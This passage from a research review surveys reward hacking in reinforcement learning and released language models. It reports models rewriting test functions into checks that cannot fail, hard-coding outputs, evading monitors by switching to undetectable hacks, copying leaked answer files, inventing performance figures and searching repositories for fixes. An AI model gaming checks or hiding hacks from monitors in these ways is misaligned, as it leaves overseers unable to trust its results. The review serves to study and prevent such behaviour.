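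Hacking also spread to other coding tasks. The researchers tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Most of the hacks hard-coded the expected outputs, a trick that the Countdown task doesn't allow. The exact percentages are uncertain because a small language model labelled the answers, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

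### The LeetCode testbed

Countdown-Code mostly tests what happens when demonstrations contain a little cheating. A testbed from December 2025 starts with the released Qwen3-4B model and adds no demonstrations. The model solves medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function or say that the model can change it. Any function with that name in the model's answer replaces the real one.

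An answer earns 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests. Before training, 0.09% of Qwen3-4B's answers exploited the loophole or tried to. The model learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers on new problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so about 93% tried to take control of the test.

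When the researchers closed the loophole and trained on the same problems, the hacking rate stayed at about zero, so the flawed reward caused the change. This agrees with *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compared released models and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, hacked far more than the related DeepSeek-V3.

The model may have thought it was supposed to write the tests, so the researchers also tried prompts that explained the function's purpose more fully. Hacking still appeared in under 200 steps, but it reached only about 21% with the most detailed prompt. They ran each variant once, so the difference may be partly chance. Some of the 79% could still come from an unclear prompt, in which case the testbed would represent a badly specified task better than it represents a model knowingly breaking a rule.

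### Failure, retreat and return

Wu and Tang used LeetCode problems and the same reward in a similar setting, where the model could overwrite the test function but was not told to. On medium and hard problems, both models went through three phases in all five random seeds.

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these answers failed. The new tests contained real checks, and the model's own program could not pass them.
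2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting tests, but replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail. This soon became the dominant behaviour.

At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its answers and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Both were also worse at writing correct programs than copies trained without access to the tests. With the test function protected, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems and its copy solved 15.2%. Llama solved 1.9% and its copy solved 6.8%.

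Wu and Tang argue that the models return to hacking because honest reward is scarce in the second phase. They tested this by making the problems easier. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never reached the third phase, while Llama, the weaker programmer, still did. They also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. With lower limits, both models reached the third phase sooner. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the limit changes the supply of honest reward without changing the problems. The result also fits the GRPO arithmetic, in which a shortcut scores most when few other answers succeed.

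Their explanation for the change in method is less well supported. They suggest that honest attempts in the second phase taught the models what kind of output would pass, which led to a better hack. A simpler explanation is that tests that can't fail are the only ones that reliably earn the reward, so training would favour them as soon as a few appeared.

The label "failed hacking" for the first phase is also debatable, because an honest programmer would write a test with real checks that rejects a wrong program. Some of the early rewriting may have been ordinary test-writing, which training then turned into cheating.

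### Interventions and what they cost

The LeetCode testbed's developers compared several ways to stop the hacking. Most of them need a *monitor*, a program that flags suspected hacks. A *penalty* lowers the reward of a flagged answer, and *screening* leaves the answer out of the training update. They tried four kinds of monitor:

- a perfect one that knew the truth,
- the perfect one with errors added at random,
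- a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity,
- another language model acting as a judge.

The table summarises the results, with three training runs for each combination.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking | Better than training without the loophole |
| Linear probe | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack | Less affected than with the judge |
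| Language-model judge | Still gave protection | Two of three runs learned to hack | Clearly worse |

Coding ability generally fell as monitors became less accurate. When a monitor flags honest answers, a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever those answers did well, while screening only discards them. With equally accurate monitors, screening reduced coding performance by about 2 percentage points less than the penalty did, but more runs began hacking. This may be partly because screening doesn't remove answers that solve the problem and also replace the test, so the model keeps getting rewarded for writing its own test function.

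A monitor that catches 90% of hacks sounds good enough, but one of the penalty runs with 90% accuracy still learned to hack. The arithmetic explains how. A flagged hack kept its 0.5 points for formatting, and a missed one earned the full 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

while an honest answer that failed earned 0.5. On a problem the model couldn't solve, hacking was still the better choice. If the penalty had lowered a flagged answer to −0.5, the average would have been −0.1 and hacking would no longer have paid. The drawback is that honest answers flagged by mistake would also lose more.

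The linear probe did better than this even though it was only about 80% accurate. A monitor's overall accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well it works, since it matters which answers the monitor gets wrong. In runs where hacking broke out, monitors became about 16 percentage points less accurate during training. The model may have been learning to evade them, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

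In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model evades a monitor in six toy environments. A very small model did simple tasks such as sorting numbers, but the reward function also rewarded an unwanted habit, and the monitor could detect only some forms of it. When the researchers penalized the detectable forms, undetectable ones largely replaced them. Their own method steers what the model learns from flagged answers into a set of extra weights, then deletes those weights. This left less hacking than any alternative they tested.

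They saw the same substitution in a version of Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B. The monitor recognised only tests that always pass. When those tests were penalised, the model stopped using them and instead learned to delete the check that each number appears exactly once, which it did in about 26% of answers. A developer relying only on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With their own method, total hacking fell to 1.6% and the model solved 79% of the problems, up from 60% before training.

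*Inoculation prompting* needs no monitor during training. Researchers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed or even wanted, then remove the instruction. They hope the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and stop without it. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, this removed almost all hacking from two models. In the LeetCode testbed, the model hacked little in some runs and almost constantly in others, and the prompt that gave the best protection harmed coding the most. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting worked as well as their own method when half of the problems offered a shortcut, but less well when all of them did. The success of inoculation prompting seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the task.

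For Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues recommend removing cheating examples before fine-tuning where possible, and otherwise penalising changes to the files. Both methods preserved the model's ability to solve the problems. Telling the model not to touch the test also reduced hacking, but the stricter of two such instructions cut the share of correct answers to zero.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

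Developers who can't close every loophole may want to know how long they can train before hacking dominates. Deng and colleagues define *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, using 33 *recipes*, which are combinations of starting model, order of problems, number of rollouts and other training settings.

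Most of the runs used the same loophole and the same 992 problems as the LeetCode testbed. Twenty runs used a different loophole, in which the model is prompted to write the simplest code that passes the examples shown and can hard-code their answers. That prompt is close to a request for hard-coding, so the other runs are better evidence about shortcuts that the designer didn't intend.

The starting rate alone doesn't determine when onset occurs. Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset, and repeated runs of one recipe, which differ only by chance, reached it at different times. The garden's amplification calculation had one task and one shortcut with a constant advantage, whereas in the coding runs hacks compete with correct answers and can spread between problems.

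The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems come last, when few correct answers compete with a hack. Wu and Tang's experiment with limits on correct answers supports this idea. Increasing the number of rollouts for each problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could also make hacking start earlier.

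In the runs with visible examples, many answers passed the examples with a genuine but incomplete solution. Blatant hard-coding was much rarer at first but came to dominate. One hard-coded answer returned 580986 for a particular 5-by-5 grid and 0 for almost every other input.

The researchers fitted their simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset of eight recipes for the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the average error was 23.5%. The simulator has an advantage because it can average over a hundred simulated runs rather than five real ones.

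The 11.3% average slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. For one of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because no run of that recipe reached onset, and the study assigns the last training step to such runs. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%, still well below the 26.9% for the real runs.

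Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among problem orders they had designed by hand to delay hacking. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the four orders they chose than with four standard ones. Before onset, the rate of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

This delay is useful, but hacking still took over eventually. The four standard orders included one that put the most hackable problems first and another that put the easy problems first, so the gain over a plain random order may be smaller. The researchers report no real training runs with the designs that the simulator rejected, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the simulator and how much from the designs.

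### How rare can a shortcut be?

The studies differ widely in how often the model took the shortcut before reinforcement learning. The table gives the hacking rates before and after training without any countermeasure.

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, LeetCode (Wu and Tang) | Frequent attempts, mostly failing | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown-Code with contaminated examples (Ward and colleagues) | 4.7% | More than half |
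| Very small model, six toy environments (Ward and colleagues) | 0.3% to 14.7% | High |
| Qwen3-4B, LeetCode testbed | 0.09% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown-Code with contaminated examples (Khalifa and colleagues) | Near zero | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown-Code with clean examples (Khalifa and colleagues) | Near zero | Near zero |

The lowest measured rate of hacking attempts that still led to widespread hacking is 0.09%, or about one answer in 1,100, in the LeetCode testbed. A person reading samples would rarely see an attempt, but each training step used 256 answers, so one would appear about every four steps. By step 80, there would have been about 18 attempts even if the rate had not risen. Some would have failed, but a successful attempt among failed answers gets nearly the largest possible score.

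The last two rows show why "near zero" is not a useful safety measurement. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked alike before reinforcement learning but ended up at opposite extremes. If a behaviour occurs in 0.09% of answers, a developer needs to sample about 3,300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many evaluations are smaller than that.

A model fine-tuned on contaminated examples can also cheat more often than the examples do. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks, and the model then hacked in 4.7% of its answers. A likely reason is that o4-mini, which wrote the solutions, cheated when it was stuck, and a weaker model that learns to do the same will be stuck more often.

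It is less clear why the clean version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never learned to hack. It produced up to 160,000 answers in training (8 rollouts for each of at most 4,000 problems, repeated five times). At a rate of 0.09%, up to about 140 of them would have been hacks. The shortcut may have been much rarer than that for this model, or hacks may have occurred but gained little because the model was already solving many problems honestly. The published results don't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the same model might start to hack on harder problems.

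The successful cases also don't show what a typical loophole would do. Ward and colleagues tuned their toy environments so that ordinary training would end in hacking, and the LeetCode testbed's developers chose problems hard enough for hacking to appear within a reasonable number of steps. Researchers are also less likely to publish an experiment in which no run finds the loophole. So although a shortcut as rare as 0.09% can take over, that figure isn't a threshold below which a model is safe.

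Whether a rare shortcut appears also depends on the amount of training. A run in the LeetCode testbed produces about 51,000 answers. A shortcut that the model takes once in a million attempts has a 5% chance of appearing in such a run, while a run a thousand times longer would contain about 50 examples. Small experiments may therefore make very rare shortcuts look safer than they would be in a larger training run.

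## Observation: case reports and released models

In small experiments, researchers can choose what a model learns from and measure how often it takes the shortcut before training. Case reports and tests of released models give much less control. But they cover larger systems, and in most of the case reports the researchers weren't trying to produce the behaviour they saw.

In each case below, an agent did something that people had not demonstrated when doing the same task. A behaviour can be missing from demonstrations because people didn't know about it, couldn't do it or were following rules, among other reasons. The agent's behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it breaks a constraint or misses the purpose of the task.

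### The CoastRunners boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people see the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean the agent had raced well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

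People could also have circled in the lagoon. Some may not have noticed how much it was worth, but OpenAI explains that the vast majority would try to finish the race. This explanation is closest to rule-keeping, although the game doesn't prohibit circling. Circling defeats the purpose of the race, so the agent's behavior is a clear case of reward hacking.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, extra reward meant to guide an agent towards a goal. Here the extra reward changed the best policy from racing to circling. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since an agent that imitated people would finish the course. This should work for an agent trained only to imitate, but if the designer then trained it on the game score, circling would still earn more than racing. The case doesn't test this, because the agent seems to have learned from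 the score alone.

### A bug in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours and reaches the next round when all have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an *evolution strategy*, a method that needs no human play. Training starts with a network of about 1.7 million random weights. In each training step, 798 randomly altered copies of the network each play one game, and a weighted average of the best 50 becomes the next network.

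In one of the three long Q\*bert runs, the agent found a bug. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* quotes the researchers as saying that the game did not advance to the second round, the platforms blinked, and the agent collected close to a million points. This happened in 8 of 30 test games, which fits the run's average score of 263,242. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so whether an agent found the bug depended on chance in training.

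Human players probably didn't know about the bug. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, said that the behaviour didn't look right and that he wouldn't expect it in the arcade version. A reader on Slashdot (2018) guessed that the fault was in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console, because people who had played the game for years had never seen it. In that case, human play on a real console would never show the bug, because players couldn't trigger it. The researchers didn't know the cause.

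This is less clearly reward hacking. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the agent's discovery of the bug as evidence that their method can find novel solutions. The agent did extremely well by score, but it failed if the aim was to clear rounds as the game's designers intended.

MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) reports another trick from the same experiments, in which the agent lost lives on purpose to make progress. The researchers let each training game continue after the first death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. This trick breaks no rule of the game, so it is closer to clever play than to reward hacking.

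### Cases with a broken rule or a missed purpose

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. The table covers five. The collection doesn't sort cases by why people avoid the behaviour, so the reasons in the third column are inferred from the accounts.

| Agent | What it did | Why human play lacks it | What it missed or broke |
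|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion reactor controller | Steadied the plasma with coils built for another purpose | Rule-keeping | The need to protect the machine |
| Minecraft player | Made items appear without crafting them | No use to a player | Making items that work |
| NetHack player | Hallucinated the character it had to find | No use to a player | Finding the real character |
| Hide-and-seek players | Rode on top of a box to reach their opponents | Inability | Using strategies a person might try |
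| StarCraft II units | Left the area where the agents controlled them | Inability | Learning to fight |

The fusion case is the closest to the flowerbed. A tokamak is a reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils, and the agent's task was to keep the plasma stable. It succeeded, but it used some coils that were not meant for this, which put heavy mechanical strain on the system. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said that engineers would never have used them this way because they knew about the strain. The engineers knew about the shortcut and could have taken it, but the reward did not account for the strain that kept them from doing so.

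The physicists who worked with the reactor asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team then removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it. The new agent controlled the plasma without the strain. The account doesn't mention any training on the engineers' own controllers, so this is evidence that a reward can omit a rule experts follow, but not that reward training can undo restraint an agent learned by imitating experts.

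The Minecraft agent did start from human behaviour. OpenAI's researchers trained a model on a small set of recordings to infer which keys and mouse movements a player had used, then applied it to a huge collection of online videos. They trained the agent to imitate the human play in those videos, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. The agent learned to select an item from the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear in the inventory without being crafted. It couldn't use the item, but it still received the reward for obtaining it.

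Human players may not have known about this glitch, but even those who did would have had no reason to use it, because an unusable crafting table is no help to a player who isn't rewarded for it. Demonstrations can therefore lack a shortcut because it is useless to the demonstrators, as well as because they don't know about it, can't perform it or are following rules against it. The account doesn't say whether anyone searched the videos for the glitch, so it may appear in a few of them.

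A version of the agent cloned only from the first few minutes of human games didn't do this. After seeing the result, the researchers hypothesised that those recordings, in which players regularly make tables and simple tools, gave the agent a stronger habit of crafting properly. If so, demonstrations of the right behaviour can protect an agent even when they don't show the wrong one.

An agent with a phantom table can't make a pickaxe, so it gives up the reward for all the later items that need one. Once an agent can make those items, the glitch lowers its total reward, and further training should discourage it. In the garden, by contrast, crossing the flowers earns the highest observed return available, so a more capable robot would have no reason to stop.

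In NetHack, a dungeon game, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other monsters. When one looked like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on a task that earlier methods often failed, and none of the earlier algorithms tested there had found this shortcut. The researchers suggest that their agent explored more deeply because it also received rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress.

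In hide-and-seek, the simulator let agents push themselves along when they weren't touching the ground, so they could move a box while standing on it, which a person can't do. In StarCraft II, the agents' units ran outside the area where the research software controlled them, and the game's own AI took over and fought for them. Because the rewards were rising, the researchers first thought the agents were learning to fight. They noticed the problem only when they watched the games.

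These accounts show that such behaviour happens, including on a physical machine, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases, and nobody has counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened, so the 26 accounts could have come from a thousand projects or a hundred thousand. The mix of causes isn't representative either, since a comical exploit in a game is more likely to become well known than a dull one in an industrial controller.

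### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit (a way of approaching an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled that some people thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game.

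Move 37 was not a hack, because it broke a convention of Go but not a rule, and it served the purpose of the game, which is to win. Human players didn't play it because they didn't know it was a good move, and teaching reinforced that ignorance.

Later events support that explanation. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that people play, then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players now study and use its versions. Dharna and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found human play improved after these programs appeared.

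Experts sometimes avoid a good strategy on purpose, too. The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of about $100. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. Diplodocus, a program for the strategy game Diplomacy, got very good results by playing Germany as a naval power. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, explained that people learn to avoid committing so heavily because they want consistent results, and he still doesn't play the full opening himself.

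A constraint learner could mistake these habits for rules, as it could with the missing tunnels in Breakout. To identify a hack, someone also has to know the task's rules and purpose.

### Thirteen released models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often 13 released language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek take shortcuts in tasks they could do honestly. The four families of tasks are processing data, investigating log files, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records, with six steps each. The models can run commands and edit files. Some of the shortcuts are the kind that common evaluation software leaves open. The prompt doesn't mention shortcuts or monitoring.

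A grader outside the model's reach checks the final result, and a separate program looks for hacks in the record of what the model did. A run can therefore be both correct and a hack. One task was to extract identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers next to the log and copied them in two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted invented performance figures and an empty file in place of a trained model.

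Inventing results is a hack by almost any definition. Copying from a file in the task folder is more debatable, because the instructions didn't mention the file or prohibit reading it. About a quarter of the recorded hacks relied on such leaked information.

The table shows the percentage of results with at least one hack. In the hard versions, the shortcuts stay the same, but the honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

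| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

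Every model hacked more on the hard tasks. This fits the small-model experiments, in which cheating gained the most when honest attempts failed. A hacking rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about the rate on harder ones.

The benchmark's best evidence about reinforcement learning is the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the two models share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, but went straight to reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. R1-Zero hacked more often on the standard tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.0% to 18.5%, compared with 0.1% to 2.6% for V3.

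But R1-Zero also didn't receive the supervised fine-tuning that V3 did. Its higher rate could come from the rewards, from the lack of good examples or from both, and the benchmark's paper acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. It would help to test the pretrained model that both came from, and a copy of it given V3's supervised fine-tuning followed by R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

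Models from other companies show a similar pattern. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models hacked more than GPT-4o, though those models differ in many other ways. The two Claude 4.5 models were trained partly with reinforcement learning and had no recorded hacks on standard tasks, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate of hacking.

The benchmark also tested four ways of closing shortcuts: limiting file access, randomising intermediate outputs, checking each step and protecting the grading files. Together they cut the hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure, protecting the grading files and checking the format of answers more strictly, cut hacking to 3.8%. So developers can prevent many hacks without making the tasks harder to complete. Success changed little partly because the outside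 grader would already have rejected many faked results. Closing shortcuts doesn't change the models themselves, so they might still take any shortcuts that remain.

The paper reports several rates below 1% for individual task families, which can't be simple proportions. Each model seems to have had 275 scored results, 240 from single steps and 35 from longer chains. With 60 single steps in each family, one hack would already be 1.7%, and adding the chains would not bring that below 1%. The 6.5% starting rate in the test of closed shortcuts is also higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, perhaps because it includes hard tasks. These problems don't cast doubt on the large gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

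The program that detects hacks may also miss some. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no hacks, but the 95% confidence upper bound is still 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than the measured hack rates of eight of the 13 models on standard tasks.

### Searching a repository for the answer

Developers often test and train coding models on old bugs from public software. They give the model a *repository*, a project's files and their history, as it stood before the bug was fixed. If they prepare the repository carelessly, it may still contain the fix. The model can then copy the fix and earn the same reward as it would for working out the answer.

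Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied whether models look for such answers when there are none to find. He removed the later history, blocked internet access and made the files read-only, so the study can count attempts to recover a solution but not successes. It tested eight models from Chinese developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 bugs and small changes from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Each model tried each task three times.

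At least one model made an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for a file type, were among the simplest. Gui found that models usually started with honest work and began searching when that stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy.

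The study's tables mark a combination of model and task if any of its three runs contained a suspicious act, but the study doesn't report a rate per run. For the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, the tables mark 43 of 80 combinations (54%), so the share of runs with such an act could be anywhere from 18% to 54%. Both MiniMax models have marks on nine of these ten tasks, while Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 have marks only on the same single task, which involved repairing a build failure. Gui accepts that what Claude Opus 4.8 did there, inspecting the installed software, was ordinary engineering.

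Several features of the design could have raised the count:

- Gui's most serious category includes looking through system folders outside the project, which an engineer might do for honest reasons.
- The models could read files but not edit them or test a fix, so searching was one of the few things left to do.
- Gui selected the tasks to be hard enough to trigger hacking, so the results don't represent everyday coding.
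- The instructions, as described, told the models to reason and use their tools but didn't forbid looking for the answer. Gui cites other audits in which naming the forbidden sources reduced such attempts.

The link with difficulty is also uncertain. Gui treats a task as hard if a model's reward varies a lot between attempts, but a task that a model always fails has no variation, so it would not count as hard. The software that ran the models may affect the comparison with Claude, since Gui built that software on Anthropic's development kit. The study left out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models.

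Gui argues that the models learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning in repositories that did contain the answers. That is plausible, since such leaks have occurred in public benchmarks and training would reward a model for exploiting them. But Gui didn't train any models or examine the training data of the models tested. Engineers often look for an existing fix before writing their own, so the models could also have learned to search from examples of this in their pretraining text.

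The same uncertainty applies to all the released models in both studies. Developers rarely publish a released model's full training data, and its weights don't reveal which demonstrations it learned from. Outside researchers can therefore observe a model taking a shortcut, but they can't verify that the shortcut was absent from its demonstrations.
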